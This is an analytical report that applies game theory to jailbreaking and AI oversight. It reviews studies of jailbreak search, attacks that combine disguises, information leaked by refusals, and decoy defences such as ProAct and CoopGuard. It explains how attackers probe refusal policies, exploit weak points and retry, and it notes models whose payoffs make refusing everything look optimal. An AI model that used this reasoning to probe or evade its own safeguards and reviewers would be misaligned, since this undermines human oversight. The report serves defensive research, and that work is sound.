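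The result can also fail when the attacker hits several targets at once. In another example, the attacker strikes two of three targets. The defender loses 11 if target 1 is attacked, or 10 if it is covered. For each of the other two, the defender loses 3 if it is attacked without cover and nothing if it is covered. A committed defender covers target 1 two thirds of the time to keep the attacker away from it, and loses 5 in total. Without commitment, coverage cannot influence the attacker's choice and saves only 1 point at target 1, so the defender leaves that target open and loses 12.5. In Korzhyk and colleagues' experiments, Stackelberg strategies were almost always also Nash strategies when the attacker had one attack, even without the condition on groups of targets, but fairly often were not when the attacker had several.

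### Can attackers really observe a chatbot's policy?

Airport police patrol in public, so an attacker can watch them for weeks before acting. A chatbot's refusal policy is only partly visible. Developers publish the principles they want their models to follow, and anyone can send a message and see whether the model refuses it. But outsiders generally cannot see classifier thresholds or find out which conversations a person has reviewed, so they have to infer what they can by probing. The requirement that the leader cannot go back on the commitment is perhaps easier to meet. Software applies the same rules to every request without anyone deciding each time whether to enforce them, although the developer can still change the rules later.

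Kim and colleagues discuss a similar problem with audits of the human feedback used to train models. They think it is unrealistic to assume an attacker knows the whole auditing strategy, but that attackers can often learn parts of it, such as whose work tends to get a second check. They therefore recommend the Stackelberg assumption as a conservative design principle, since a policy that is robust when some of it leaks will probably also be robust when less of it leaks.

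That argument is a good one for policies that rely on blocking attacks, but it does not hold for policies that rely on deterrence, because the defender has to make sure attackers know about them. In the running example, a defender who enforces 75% of the time loses 371 points if the attackers know about the policy. If they don't know and all 100 of them try, 40 succeed and the defender loses 2,371 points, compared with 1,495 under full enforcement.

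*Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) studies games in which the follower can observe only some of the leader's choices. In the following game, the follower cannot distinguish row a from row b, or row c from row d.

| | Follower: A | Follower: B |
|---|---|---|
| Leader: a | 7, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Leader: b | 6, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Leader: c | 5, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Leader: d | 4, 1 | 1, 0 |

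Without any commitment, the leader plays a, the follower answers with B, and the leader gets 2. With full commitment, the leader can play a and b half the time each, which persuades the follower to choose A and gives the leader 6.5. If the follower can't tell a from b, this plan is not credible, because a always gives the leader more than b and the follower wouldn't notice the switch. The leader can still build a reputation for how often they choose from each pair. The most they can then get is 3.5, by playing a and d half the time each.

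Suppose a developer promises to review flagged conversations thoroughly, but attackers cannot tell a thorough review from a hasty one. Attackers have reason to doubt the promise, because hasty reviews take less work. They can see how many accounts the developer closes, so the developer can commit to that number more easily than to the quality of the reviews. An independent auditor could make the promise about quality more credible.

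### When secrecy is better

Sometimes the defender does better by hiding information. In *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games*, Guo, An and colleagues describe a police station that has one patrol on some days and two on others, with equal probability. It protects three districts, two worth 12 to an attacker and one worth 2, and the game is zero-sum. If the police reveal how many patrols they have, they lose 6 on a one-patrol day and 1.5 on a two-patrol day, an average of 3.75.

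Now suppose the police always show one patrol and disguise the other when they have it. On two-patrol days they cover both valuable districts completely. The attacker cannot tell which kind of day it is. It expects 3 from either valuable district and 2 from the third, so it still attacks a valuable one. The police lose 6 on one-patrol days and nothing on the others, which reduces their average loss to 3.

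Guo and colleagues prove that in zero-sum versions of their game, this kind of secrecy is never worse for the defender than revealing the resources and committing. In other games, secrecy can be worse. For example, if the police gain 8 from catching an attacker in the third district, they can lure the attacker there on a two-patrol day by revealing both patrols and committing. This earns them 0.5, whereas secrecy still earns them 0.

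The attacker in this example knows how common two-patrol days are. The police hide only which kind of day it is. A developer could likewise publish its refusal rules without announcing how many reviewers are on duty. The comparison is imperfect because the attacker in the police game acts once, whereas a jailbreaker who can probe many times may discover how much review capacity the developer has.

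### Applying security games to AI oversight

Kim and colleagues propose three uses for security games in AI oversight but do not test any of them. One is auditing training feedback. According to research they cite, corrupting 1–5% of the human preference data can noticeably change a model's outputs, and a developer cannot check every item. The developer could use a security game to direct checks to the items that would do the most harm and to make the timing of those checks hard to predict. The main difficulty is estimating the payoffs. The developer would have to know how much each piece of data changes the model's behaviour, even though the data are noisy and change over time, and annotators may collude.

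Developers could also use the game to plan testing before release, when they have to divide a limited number of reviewers, some human and some weaker AI models, among domains such as coding, medicine and law. The solution to the game would determine how much attention each domain gets, and the reviewers would then look for jailbreaks within it. The difficulties include giving enough weight to rare disasters, comparing reviewers who make different kinds of mistakes, and representing tasks that combine several domains. Developers also have little data on how attackers behave.

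The remaining proposal is to use the game to decide which model should handle which task, given that attackers will look for the tasks assigned to weaker models. Such a system would have to work in real time while learning the models' weaknesses. Kim and colleagues also note that security games normally have a clear list of targets, while a language model can receive an almost unlimited variety of tasks and its failures may be subtle or delayed.

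### How well does the analogy hold?

That difference matters a great deal for jailbreaking, because a developer can list domains of misuse but not all the ways of asking for something within a domain. An unlisted target gets no protection. Suppose the example with two review domains had a third, worth 3 to the attacker, that the defender hadn't thought of. The attacker would attack it and get 3. If the defender had known about it and divided the reviews optimally, the attacker would have got only 12/7, or about 1.7.

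Reviewing a request also doesn't guarantee stopping an attack. If a review stops an attack with probability e, the best coverage of the first domain in the original two-domain example is (3 + e)/(5e), capped at 1. For e = 0.8, coverage is 95% and the loss is 0.96, compared with 0.8 when reviews always work. If e is 0.75 or less, the defender should always review the first domain, and randomizing no longer helps. New jailbreak methods reduce e, so a schedule that was optimal at release can become wrong even if the targets' values don't change.

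The standard security game also ends after one attack. A jailbreaker who can attack both domains at once would get an average of 1.6 from a defender who reviews the first domain 80% of the time. Always reviewing the first domain, which is the best fixed choice against a single attack, would reduce this to 1, the lowest any policy can achieve against two. Retries also help the attacker. If the defender keeps the 80% policy and makes a fresh draw for each attempt, an attacker who tries the first domain five times has a 67% chance of finding it unreviewed at least once.

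## Which equilibria have been worked out for jailbreaking, and what do they assume?

Two papers have worked out equilibria for jailbreaking. Han and Zhu (2025), in *A Dynamic Stackelberg Game Framework for Agentic AI Defense Against LLM Jailbreaking*, model a conversation move by move and look for the defender's best reply at each point. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills*, treat each attempt as a single encounter in which the attacker can disguise a request in more ways than the defender can prepare for. Both games are zero-sum, and neither includes benign users.

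### A conversation as a game tree

Han and Zhu model jailbreaking as a game tree, which shows every way the game can unfold. The tree starts with the attacker's first message, and each later point stands for one possible conversation so far. The defender can accept a message, reject it or redirect the conversation. The attacker sees the reply and chooses the next message. The conversation ends in a jailbreak, a block or a safe interaction within a fixed number of rounds. In the version revised in March 2026, a jailbreak is worth 1 to the attacker and −1 to the defender, and the other two outcomes are worth 0 to both. The game has perfect information, meaning both players always know everything that has happened.

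Backward induction solves such a game from the end. In the last round, one finds the attacker's best message after each possible reply, and then the reply that leaves the defender best off. The result becomes the value of that point in the tree, and the same calculation gives the values one round earlier, until it reaches the start. In symbols,

V(h) = max over a of V(h, a, BR(a)),

where h is the conversation so far, a is a possible reply, BR(a) is the attacker's best response to it, and V is the defender's payoff if both sides play optimally from there on.

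For example, suppose the attacker has asked an opening question. If the defender answers it, one of the attacker's two possible follow-ups produces a jailbreak and the other fails. If the defender redirects the conversation to general safety advice, both follow-ups fail. If the defender rejects the question, the conversation ends. The attacker would choose the follow-up that works, so answering is worth −1 to the defender, while redirecting and rejecting are both worth 0. The defender should therefore redirect or reject, but the payoffs don't reward choosing the more helpful of the two.

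Repeating this calculation at every point gives what Han and Zhu call a subgame-perfect Stackelberg equilibrium. The defender is the leader because in each round it replies first and anticipates the attacker's response. "Subgame-perfect" means both strategies remain optimal from every point in the tree, including points sensible players would never reach.

This defender commits to one reply at a time rather than to a policy. Subgame perfection rules out the deterrent policy in the running example, because a defender who chose afresh at each point would stop enforcing refusals once the attackers had left. Han and Zhu's defender is no worse off for this, since commitment never helps in a zero-sum game. But for the same reason, a developer cannot use their equilibrium to estimate the value of a credible refusal policy.

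### From the whole tree to a neighbourhood

Nobody can write out the full game tree for a real language model, and Han and Zhu call solving it intractable. They explore part of it with Rapidly-exploring Random Trees, a path-planning method that Steven LaValle introduced in 1998. The search works in a space where messages with similar meanings lie close together. It repeatedly picks a random point, finds the nearest message already tried, and extends the tree from that message toward the point.

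They also replace the full equilibrium with a local one. A message that does not produce a jailbreak is in a local ε-equilibrium if the attacker's expected gain from switching to a nearby message is at most ε. A jailbreak counts as 1 and everything else as 0, so this expected gain is the probability that a nearby message succeeds.

Han and Zhu distinguish three regimes. In disequilibrium, the attacker's current message succeeds. In fragile safety, the current message fails but many of its neighbours succeed, so the condition holds only if ε is close to 1, where it guarantees almost nothing. In a robust local equilibrium, the current message and nearly all of its neighbours fail. The idea of fragile safety is useful for evaluation because a test that sends one fixed wording could record a safe response even when many neighbouring messages would succeed.

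In the abstract of the version listed by ICLR, a machine-learning conference, Han and Zhu write that the local condition explains when the attacker can no longer obtain profitable deviations. That is too strong, because a low average still allows some profitable deviations. With ε = 0.05, an attacker who makes independent tries nearby has a better than even chance of success within 14 tries and a 90% chance within 45. *MAGIC* raises a related objection to the guarantee for Self-RedTeam, which ensures safety only on average over the responses to a prompt. The local condition also covers only nearby messages, but a real attacker can start again with a completely different approach.

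### Blocking the neighbourhood of known attacks

Han and Zhu's defence, the Purple Agent, is designed to bring about the robust regime. It keeps one list of messages that have produced jailbreaks and another of messages that did so in simulation. After each harmless exchange, it generates several messages an attacker might send next and tests them on the model. It then rejects any new message within a distance of 0.35 of a listed one. This distance corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.94, where 1 means that the vectors representing the two messages point in the same direction.

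A guided version of the search also tries several continuations and concentrates on the branches that have succeeded most often. The table gives the average number of successful jailbreaks over five runs, first without this defence and then with it.

| Model and query budget | Plain search | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, 50 | 17.6 → 4.2 | 17.0 → 5.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 100 | 34.8 → 7.2 | 46.4 → 17.7 |
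| DeepSeek-V3, 200 | 54.4 → 13.3 | 79.0 → 39.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, 100 | 27.2 → 19.4 | 33.8 → 27.2 |
| Qwen-Plus, 100 | 29.4 → 7.4 | 31.0 → 18.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, 100 | 26.2 → 14.2 | 36.0 → 23.4 |

The average number of jailbreaks fell in every case, and on DeepSeek-V3 the defence prevented about three quarters of the plain search's successes at each budget. It was less effective against the guided search, where the reduction shrank from 71% at 50 queries to 62% at 100 and 50% at 200. An attacker with enough queries to search for the best branches apparently finds regions that the lists do not yet cover. On Llama, the fall of 6.6 jailbreaks against the guided search is smaller than the standard deviation in either condition, so with five runs it could be due to chance.

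About one query in five still worked (39.4 successes in 200 queries). That rate is a rough estimate of ε along the attacker's path, and it is far above the near-zero value that a robust equilibrium requires. Han and Zhu's evidence for the equilibrium is a pair of scatter plots, in which dense clusters of jailbreaks become isolated points once the defence is on. But any plot with half as many points will look sparser, and t-SNE, which produced these plots, does not preserve density reliably.

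In the guided runs with 200 queries, the defence blocked about 19 messages per run, but the number of jailbreaks fell by about 40. This is probably because a blocked message drops out of the search tree, along with everything the search would have built on it. A human attacker could keep pursuing a promising idea after one wording of it was blocked.

The defence also needs a judge that can recognize a jailbreak immediately, because it adds to its lists after each query. A developer with such a judge could just use it to withhold the harmful answer. Remembering past attacks is more useful when detection is slow or expensive, as with offline monitoring, but then the attacker has more time to exploit a region before the defence closes it.

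### When blocking costs nothing

The 2025 version of the game gave the defender 1 point for a block and 0 for a safe interaction, so the defender scored higher by refusing an innocent question than by answering it. The revision made the two payoffs equal, which removed the reward for refusing but added no penalty. Refusing everything therefore remains optimal, as La Malfa and colleagues proved for payoffs of this kind.

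Han and Zhu infer from the small number of blocks that their defence is well targeted and does not indiscriminately reduce the model's usefulness. However, all the blocked messages came from the attack search, so the count does not measure how many ordinary messages lie within 0.35 of a listed one. In a multi-turn attack, the listed messages may look harmless, and then their neighbours will include many messages that benign users send.

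In the running example, the defence reduced the success per query of the 200-query guided search on DeepSeek-V3 by 19.8 percentage points. At the break-even ratio of 1.98, the defence would be worthwhile if it turned away fewer than 10% of benign users. On Llama the limit would be about 3%. These limits assume one query per attacker. If attackers can keep trying until they succeed, a defence that lets one query in five succeed prevents very little harm and justifies hardly any refusals.

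### A defender with a limited budget

Wu and colleagues ask how far a fixed amount of defensive effort can go. The attacker starts with a harmful intent i, which occurs with known probability p(i), and hides it behind k "skills", or disguises, drawn from a list S. The set of possible combinations is S^(k). The defender examines both the prompt and the response, then blocks the exchange or lets it through. The attacker gets 1 if the exchange gets through and 0 otherwise.

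For each pair of an intent and a combination of disguises, the defence has an accuracy, which is the chance that it stops the attack. The defender has c units of effort to divide among the pairs. In the simplest case, one unit assigned to a pair raises the accuracy for that pair from 0 to 1 and does not affect any other pair. The attacker knows the accuracies and, for each intent, chooses the combination with the lowest accuracy.

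To protect an intent at all, the defender must therefore protect it against every combination equally, since any gap is where the attacker will go. Raising the accuracy for one intent by x costs x units for each combination, or x|S^(k)| in total, where |S^(k)| is the number of combinations. It reduces the attacker's overall success by xp(i). The defender gets the most for each unit by spending everything on the most common intent. The attacker's success at equilibrium is then

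1 − (c/|S^(k)|) × max p(i),

as long as the budget is no larger than the number of combinations. The attacker can guarantee this much by choosing every combination with equal probability, so the defender would gain nothing by moving second.

Suppose the list has 20 disguises, the budget is 10 units and the most common intent has probability 0.2.

| Disguises combined | Possible combinations | Attacker's success |
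|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 190 | 0.989 |
| 3 | 1,140 | 0.998 |

With one disguise, the defender stops half the attempts at the most common intent and none of the others, which reduces overall success by half of 0.2, or 0.1. With three disguises, the same effort stops fewer than 1% of attempts even at that intent, and the defender would need 570 units instead of 10 to bring overall success back to 0.90. The requirement rises so sharply because the number of ways to choose k items from a list grows quickly with k, until k reaches half the list's length.

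The defender does even worse if the intents are equally common, because protecting any one of them then helps little. With 100 equally likely intents and one disguise, the attacker's success is 0.995. A calculation made for this report gives the same value when attackers can choose their intent freely, because the defender must then spread the budget evenly over all the intents.

In a variant of the game, each added disguise makes the answer less useful, because the attacker has to extract what they wanted from it. The attacker's best number of disguises is therefore finite. If each disguise removes 5% of the remaining usefulness, the attacker's expected payoff in the example is 0.855 with one disguise, 0.893 with two and 0.856 with three. A developer facing such an attacker could concentrate on moderately disguised requests.

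### How much depends on transfer between defences

The results in the table assume that preparing for one combination gives no protection against any other, which Wu and colleagues present as a conservative case. Their general model includes a transfer matrix, which specifies how much each unit of preparation for one combination helps against each of the others.

Even a little transfer changes the answer a great deal, as another calculation added here shows. Suppose each unit spent on one combination also gives a tenth of a unit of protection against every other. Fully protecting one intent against all 1,140 combinations of three disguises then costs

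1,140 / (1 + 0.1 × 1,139) ≈ 9.9 units,

compared with 1,140 units without transfer. The budget of 10 covers the most common intent completely, and the attacker's success falls from 0.998 to about 0.80. However many combinations there are, the cost per intent never exceeds 10 units, so adding disguises no longer helps the attacker. With transfer of one hundredth of a unit, success is still about 0.98.

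The more realistic variant limits the total protection that any one combination can receive from effort spent elsewhere. This limit still allows a defence that covers every combination at once, which it was meant to rule out. A single measure that helped against every combination would count only once towards each combination's total. A classifier that recognized dangerous content in the answer, however the user phrased the question, might come close to such a measure.

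How much real defences transfer has to be measured, and the human tests of 2024 give reason not to assume that they transfer well. Wu and colleagues' experiments suggest that combining disguises helps, but less than the formula might imply. Their attack first probes the target for weak points and then concentrates on them. They count an attempt as successful if it passes the filters and a rating model rates the response as at all useful for the harmful intent. On GPT-3.5, the success rate rose from 20% with a list of two disguises to 31% with five and 45% with ten. Combining two disguises from the list of ten gives 45 possible combinations, but this raised the success rate only to 50%.

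The attack outperformed four older ones on three of the four main target models, all of which are now old. On GPT-4, one of the three, it succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 31% for the best older attack. The results support the claim that attackers benefit from looking for a defence's weakest point, which holds with or without transfer. They do not test the prediction that the defender "will completely fail" as combinations multiply. The plain-language summary in the ICML 2026 version of *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Attacks on Large Language Models via Compositional Skills* makes a more cautious claim about limits to "straightforward defense approaches".

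### If the attacker believes a false picture

The defender struggles in this game because it has to cover every combination. Wu and colleagues show that it no longer has to if it can make the attacker believe that one combination is the weakest. For instance, the defender might appear to accept harmful requests that use this combination but return harmless, uninformative answers. The attacker then concentrates on that combination, and the defender can stop an intent completely with a single unit.

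Their theorem says that the defender should spend its units on the most common intents in order. If the probabilities from highest to lowest are p₁, p₂ and so on, and c is a whole number, the attacker's success is

1 − (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_c).

The result no longer depends on the number of combinations, and it is never worse for the defender than the equilibrium without deception. Suppose the intent with probability 0.2 is joined by 16 others with probability 0.05 each. Ten units then cover 0.2 + 9 × 0.05 = 0.65 of all attempts, so the attacker's success rate is 0.35. With three disguises and an attacker who knows the truth, it is 0.998.

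The attacker's strategy is a best response to a defence that does not exist, so this is not an equilibrium in the ordinary sense. If the attacker found out, they could switch to any other combination and succeed every time, because the defender protects only the chosen one. The deception would also mislead benign users whose requests resemble the chosen combination, and a useless answer that looks genuine may be worse for them than an open refusal.

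The experiment on this defence forced the attacker to use the combinations that the target already resisted best. Attack success fell by between 40% (on GPT-4) and 71% (on GPT-3.5). This measures how much a defender would gain if the deception worked, but doesn't test whether it would work against an attacker who checks the answers.

### What both games leave out about repeated play

Han and Zhu's game covers a single conversation with many turns. The attacker cannot open a new session, and the defender cannot close an account. Attempting a jailbreak never lowers the attacker's payoff, so no defence can deter an attacker from trying. The game counts a jailbreak as a single win worth 1, but the experiments count dozens in a run, with no indication of whether the later ones give the attacker anything new.

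Wu and colleagues' success rates are for a single attempt. In the example with one disguise, the defender stops half the attempts at the most common intent. If the outcomes are independent, an attacker who tries four times has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once, so even the one intent that gets the whole budget is barely protected. The defender also cannot use failed attempts as evidence about the person making them.

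The paper includes a 12,000-round simulation in which the defender keeps adjusting its allocation until the attacker's success settles at the value in the formula. But the simulated attacker knows the current accuracies in every round, which a real attacker would have to discover. At the five probes per combination used in the experiments, testing all 1,140 combinations of three disguises would take 5,700 queries for one intent. An attacker facing a perfectly even defence could skip this search, because every combination would work equally well. If the defence is strong in most places and weak in a few, the large number of combinations makes the task harder for the attacker too.

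Neither game covers the slower contest in which developers find and repair flaws while attackers look for them. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, work out an equilibrium for it. The defender first chooses how much to invest in finding a flaw before anyone exploits it and in repairing it afterwards. The attacker sees these investments and decides how much effort to put into searching. Let m be the rate at which the defender finds the flaw and μ the rate at which it repairs a flaw already in use. Let v be the attacker's gain for each day the flaw stays usable, r the rate at which one unit of effort finds it, and c_A the cost of that unit. The attacker gives up when

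m × μ ≥ vr/c_A.

Otherwise, the attacker gets in before the defender finds the flaw with probability 1 − √(mμc_A/(vr)).

For example, if v = 10, r = 0.1 per day and c_A = 1, the threshold is 1. A defender who needs four days on average to find the flaw and one day to repair it has m = 0.25 and μ = 1, and the attacker wins the race half the time. Repairing twice as fast does not speed up the defender's search, but it reduces the attacker's chance of winning to 29% because the attacker has less reason to search for a flaw that can be used for less time. If the defender also finds flaws twice as fast, the product mμ reaches 1 and the attacker stops searching.

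Deterrence may still cost more than it is worth. If repairs still take one day and the defender loses 50 points for each day of compromise, Majumdar and Chavan's result implies that the defender should pay for full deterrence only if raising m by one unit costs no more than 25 points. Between 25 and 50 points, it should buy some extra testing and accept that attacks will continue, and above 50 it should buy none. The model counts only the defender's investments and the damage from attacks as expenses, so a repair that makes the chatbot refuse thousands of harmless requests looks as good as one that makes it refuse none.

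## What does each reply teach the attacker?

Unlike the simulated attacker in Wu and colleagues' game, a real attacker has to infer the strength of the defence from replies. Each reply therefore gives or withholds help and also changes what the attacker believes about the refusal policy. Game theorists call this a signalling game. *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2017) describes such a game as one in which a sender with private information acts, and a receiver sees the action and responds. A refusal can be a signal even if the defender didn't intend it as one.

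Suppose the defender in the scrutiny game has permanently chosen one kind of scrutiny, and the attacker thinks both kinds are equally likely. A disguised single message succeeds 10% of the time if the defender scrutinizes messages and 50% of the time if it scrutinizes conversations. The attacker should then put the probability of message scrutiny at 64% after one refusal, or 17% after one success.

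### Measuring a reply in bits

Mutual information is the average amount by which seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. One bit settles a yes-or-no question whose answers were equally likely. In the example, each reply gives roughly 0.15 bits of information about the kind of scrutiny, and it would give none if both kinds led to refusals equally often.

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, use this measure to estimate how many queries an attack needs. Let T be the hidden property the attacker wants to learn, Z what the attacker sees in one reply, and I(Z;T) the mutual information between them. If the attacker accepts a probability of error ε, the paper's bound on the number of queries N is

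N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I(Z;T).

Halving the information each reply leaks doubles the number of queries an attacker needs. Reducing the error from 1% to 0.01% also only doubles it. Kaneko and Baldwin argue that an attacker can come close to this number by adding up the evidence from each reply and stopping once it is strong enough.

However, the formula is not a strict minimum for yes-or-no questions. With an error of 5%, it gives a minimum of 30 queries in the scrutiny example, but a direct calculation for this report shows that 12 are enough. The attacker concludes that the defender scrutinizes messages if at most three of the 12 attempts succeed, and is wrong 4.9% of the time. The formula can overestimate because the answer to a yes-or-no question contains at most one bit, while log₂(1/ε) grows without limit as ε shrinks. It is more reliable as a scaling law for how the number of queries changes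 with the leak.

A reply can carry more than one bit when the attacker wants more than a yes or no. *Spore* (2026), a paper about extracting private data, applies the same formula and estimates that its attack on GPT-5.4 obtains between 1 and 1.5 bits per query.

### How well the scaling law fits

Kaneko and Baldwin tested seven models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three versions of OLMo 2 and two of Llama 4. Besides jailbreaks, they studied attempts to extract a developer's hidden instructions and to recover text that a model had been trained to forget. The attacker saw either the answer alone or the answer with the model's written reasoning, its token probabilities (the probability it assigned to each piece of text), or both. A small neural network estimated how much each kind of reply revealed about whether the attack had succeeded.

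If the number of queries is inversely proportional to the leak, a plot of one against the other on logarithmic scales has a slope of −1. The average slopes were between −0.97 and −1.03 for attacks that adapted to the replies, and between −0.32 and 0.26 for attacks that kept rewording a request without using the replies. This fits the theory, since a leak can only help an attacker who uses it.

According to the paper's summary, attacks took about a thousand queries when the attacker saw only answers, about a hundred with token probabilities, and a few dozen with the full reasoning. Its results section reports a smaller effect, with roughly ten times fewer queries when the attacker saw both token probabilities and reasoning. Making the model's output less random reduced the information leaked and increased the number of queries needed. The models tested are now old, and the size of the effect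 may differ on current ones.

The bound also ignores success by chance. The attacker with a 2% chance per attempt has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 150 independent attempts, even if the replies leak nothing, whereas the formula would then require infinitely many attempts. The theorem also treats T as fixed, but in the experiments T records whether a particular reply was harmful, which depends on the prompt. Finally, the bound does not count what benign users lose when a developer hides reasoning or explanations from everyone.

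### Using a secret gives it away

The theorem assumes a fixed limit on how much each reply leaks, but a strategic defender can also choose when to use what it knows. Aumann and Maschler studied this kind of choice in repeated games with one informed player, which they first described in reports for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in the 1960s.

The table shows what the informed player wins in each round of the earlier two-game example, where only that player knows whether the game is A or B.

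| | Opponent: left | Opponent: right |
|---|---|---|
| Informed player: top | 1 in game A, 0 in game B | 0 in both |
| Informed player: bottom | 0 in both | 0 in game A, 1 in game B |

Playing top in game A and bottom in game B earns 1/2 once and nothing afterwards, because it reveals which game is being played. Picking rows at random keeps that secret and earns 1/4 in every round. The two plans tie over two rounds, and random play is better over three or more. An informed player who knows which round is the last can do better still by playing at random until then and using the secret in the last round, which gives an average of 0.3 over five rounds.

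Aumann and Maschler's theorem covers the general case. Let p be the probability that the opponent assigns to game A, and let u(p) be the value of the game if the informed player ignores the secret. In the example, u(p) = p(1 − p). As Renault explains, revealing information splits the opponent's belief into several possible later beliefs, whose average is still p. The informed player's best long-run payoff is the highest average of u that such a split can produce. Mathematicians call this payoff, as a function of p, the concavification of u, which is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u.

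In the example, u is highest at p = 1/2 and falls to 0 when the opponent is certain, so any split lowers the average. In other games u dips in the middle, and revealing part of the secret helps the informed player. In the partly revealing example, the informed player picks one of two rows at random and plays it forever. The odds are three to one in favour of one row in game A, and three to one in favour of the other in game B. The opponent's belief moves from 1/2 to either 3/4 or 1/4 and never reaches certainty.

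People seem to find it hard to ignore what they know. In *Using or Hiding Private Information* (Jacquemet and Koessler, 2011), volunteers played games of this kind for one to five rounds. The informed players could not completely ignore their information when they should have, although their earnings mostly matched the theory.

The theorem is about long-run average payoffs, but an attacker may need only one success. *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2025) studies some other payoffs and notes that, with general payoffs, such a game may have no value. A defender can therefore use the theorem to reason about jailbreaks, but can't get the optimal policy from it.

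### Refusing now or acting later

The following application to jailbreaking is this report's own, not a published result. Suppose the defender can recognize an attacker's method, and the attacker doesn't know this. If the defender refuses at once, it reveals that it can recognize the method, and the attacker will look for another. If it answers and silently logs the sessions, it can later close all the linked accounts together.

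Let the attacker plan n sessions that each do the same amount of harm. An immediate refusal prevents the harm of s sessions before the attacker finds a method that the defender cannot recognize. Alternatively, the defender logs k sessions and then closes the accounts, which ends the attack with probability r and otherwise has no effect. This prevents the harm of r(n − k) sessions on average, so waiting is better when

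r(n − k) > s.

With ten planned sessions, three of them logged, if a refusal would protect only one session, waiting is better than refusing when closure works more than 14% of the time. If a refusal would protect four sessions, closure has to work more than 57% of the time.

Waiting to intervene suits gradual attacks better, since the early answers reveal little. It also spares benign users a needless refusal and gives the defender time to gather evidence before closing an account. It makes little sense if the first answer does most of the harm, as complete instructions for a weapon would.

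The defender must also consider what other attackers will learn. *Information Spillover in Multiple Zero-Sum Games* (Pahl, 2021) analyses an informed player who faces two uninformed opponents at once and must decide how much to reveal to each when information can spill from one game into the other. Closing one account can similarly warn the people behind linked accounts, which is a reason to close them all at the same time.

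A defender who suspects an attack has several possible replies.

| Reply | What the attacker can learn | What a benign user gets by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform refusal | That the attempt failed | No help and no hint about what went wrong |
| Explained refusal | Which part of the attempt caused the refusal | A chance to correct the request |
| Answer now, action later | Little until the defender acts | Help at first, but perhaps a closed account later |
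| Decoy answer | Something false, unless the attacker checks it | False information that looks genuine |

### Explaining a refusal

*FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) studies guardrails that check an AI agent's actions before the agent carries them out. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to adjust a rent payment according to a landlord's notice. An attacker has added a line to the notice that redirects the rent to another account, and the guardrail rejects the resulting payment.

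If the guardrail gives only a fixed refusal, the agent abandons the task. If it explains that a new recipient must appear in two transaction records, the agent looks for a second record and the attacker forges one. It is safer to tell the agent that the user's request covers a change to the amount but not to the recipient. The agent can then correct the payment without the attacker learning of a condition to fake.

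Man and colleagues trained a guardrail's written instructions against an attacker who reads every message. In one comparison, attacks succeeded 30.3% of the time when the guardrail refused silently and 39.3% when it gave explanations that followed handwritten rules. With the learned instructions, attacks succeeded 31.1% of the time, and the agent's completion rate for benign tasks under attack was 9.8 percentage points higher. Carefully chosen explanations can apparently help legitimate users without helping attackers much.

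But these explanations rely on a request that comes from an authenticated user and that the attacker cannot change. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, so the defender has no trustworthy request to rely on. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as both agent and guardrail, 24.5% of attacks succeeded when the requester was malicious, compared with 6.3% when an attacker interfered with a legitimate user's task. The two groups contain different tasks, so the source of the request may not explain the whole gap.

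### Decoy answers

Pawlick and colleagues use a definition of deception that includes causing a false belief and preventing a true one. By this definition, silent logging can be deceptive, but a decoy answer goes further because it gives the user false information.

*Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes ProAct, a system that sends decoys to automated attackers, which use a judge to decide whether they have succeeded. When the model refuses, ProAct replaces the refusal with harmless text that looks like a harmful answer, such as meaningless content in Morse code. It revises the text until its own judge rates it harmful. If the attacker's judge also rates it harmful, the attack stops.

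On HarmBench, ProAct reduced the success rate of the multi-turn X-Teaming attack from 54% to 29% on GPT-5-mini and from 100% to 9% on GPT-OSS-20B. However, GPT-4.1-mini served as the attacker, evaluator and related agents in these experiments. A decoy that fools one judge is more likely to fool another built on the same model, so an attacker with a different judge might be harder to deceive.

*CoopGuard*, which Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) published in April, extends this approach over several turns. It follows *HoneyTrap* (2026), an earlier system of theirs that also delays and misleads attackers. CoopGuard consists of four agents, each a language model with its own role:

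- The Deferring Agent scores how suspicious the conversation is, giving recent messages more weight, and stalls with vague answers.
- The Tempting Agent writes decoys that fit the ones it has already given.
- The Forensic Agent keeps a log and looks for patterns of attack.
- The System Agent combines their results, decides how to respond and updates the record for the next turn.

In the August 2026 version, *Stateful Cooperative Agents Safeguarding LLMs Against Evolving Multi-Turn Attacks*, the System Agent chooses whether to monitor, delay, misdirect, refuse or escalate. Across GPT-5, Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-V3, the average attack success rate was 3.2%, and the system misdirected the attacker in 34.1% of cases.

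The April paper claims that CoopGuard reduces attack success by 78.9% compared with other defences, and the August version claims 69%, although both report the same success rates for multi-turn attacks. The 69% figure matches the reduction relative to the average of the five other defences. The best of these, GoalPriority, which simply makes the model put safety first, allowed 4.3% of attacks to succeed. CoopGuard's rate is about a quarter lower, and on Gemini the difference (2.6% against 2.8%) is within the margin of error.

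Attackers also used roughly three times as many tokens against CoopGuard as against the other defences. In the running example, tripling the cost of an attempt deterred an attacker with a 2% chance of success. But tokens are cheap, and for many attackers they will be a small part of the total cost.

### Do decoys survive an attacker who checks?

The test attacks for CoopGuard came mostly from a fixed collection of 5,200 prompts. No attacker checked whether answers were genuine or compared them across sessions, so the results don't show how well the decoys would work against someone who suspects them.

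An attacker who knows about the decoys should not stop at the first apparent success. If CoopGuard's decoys looked exactly like real answers, about 91% of apparent successes would be fake (34.1 out of 37.3). An answer worth 100 points if genuine would then be worth about 9 to an attacker who couldn't check it. Wu and colleagues' theorem about misled attackers assumes that they hold a false belief about the defence, but attackers would trust answers less even if they knew exactly how often the defender lies.

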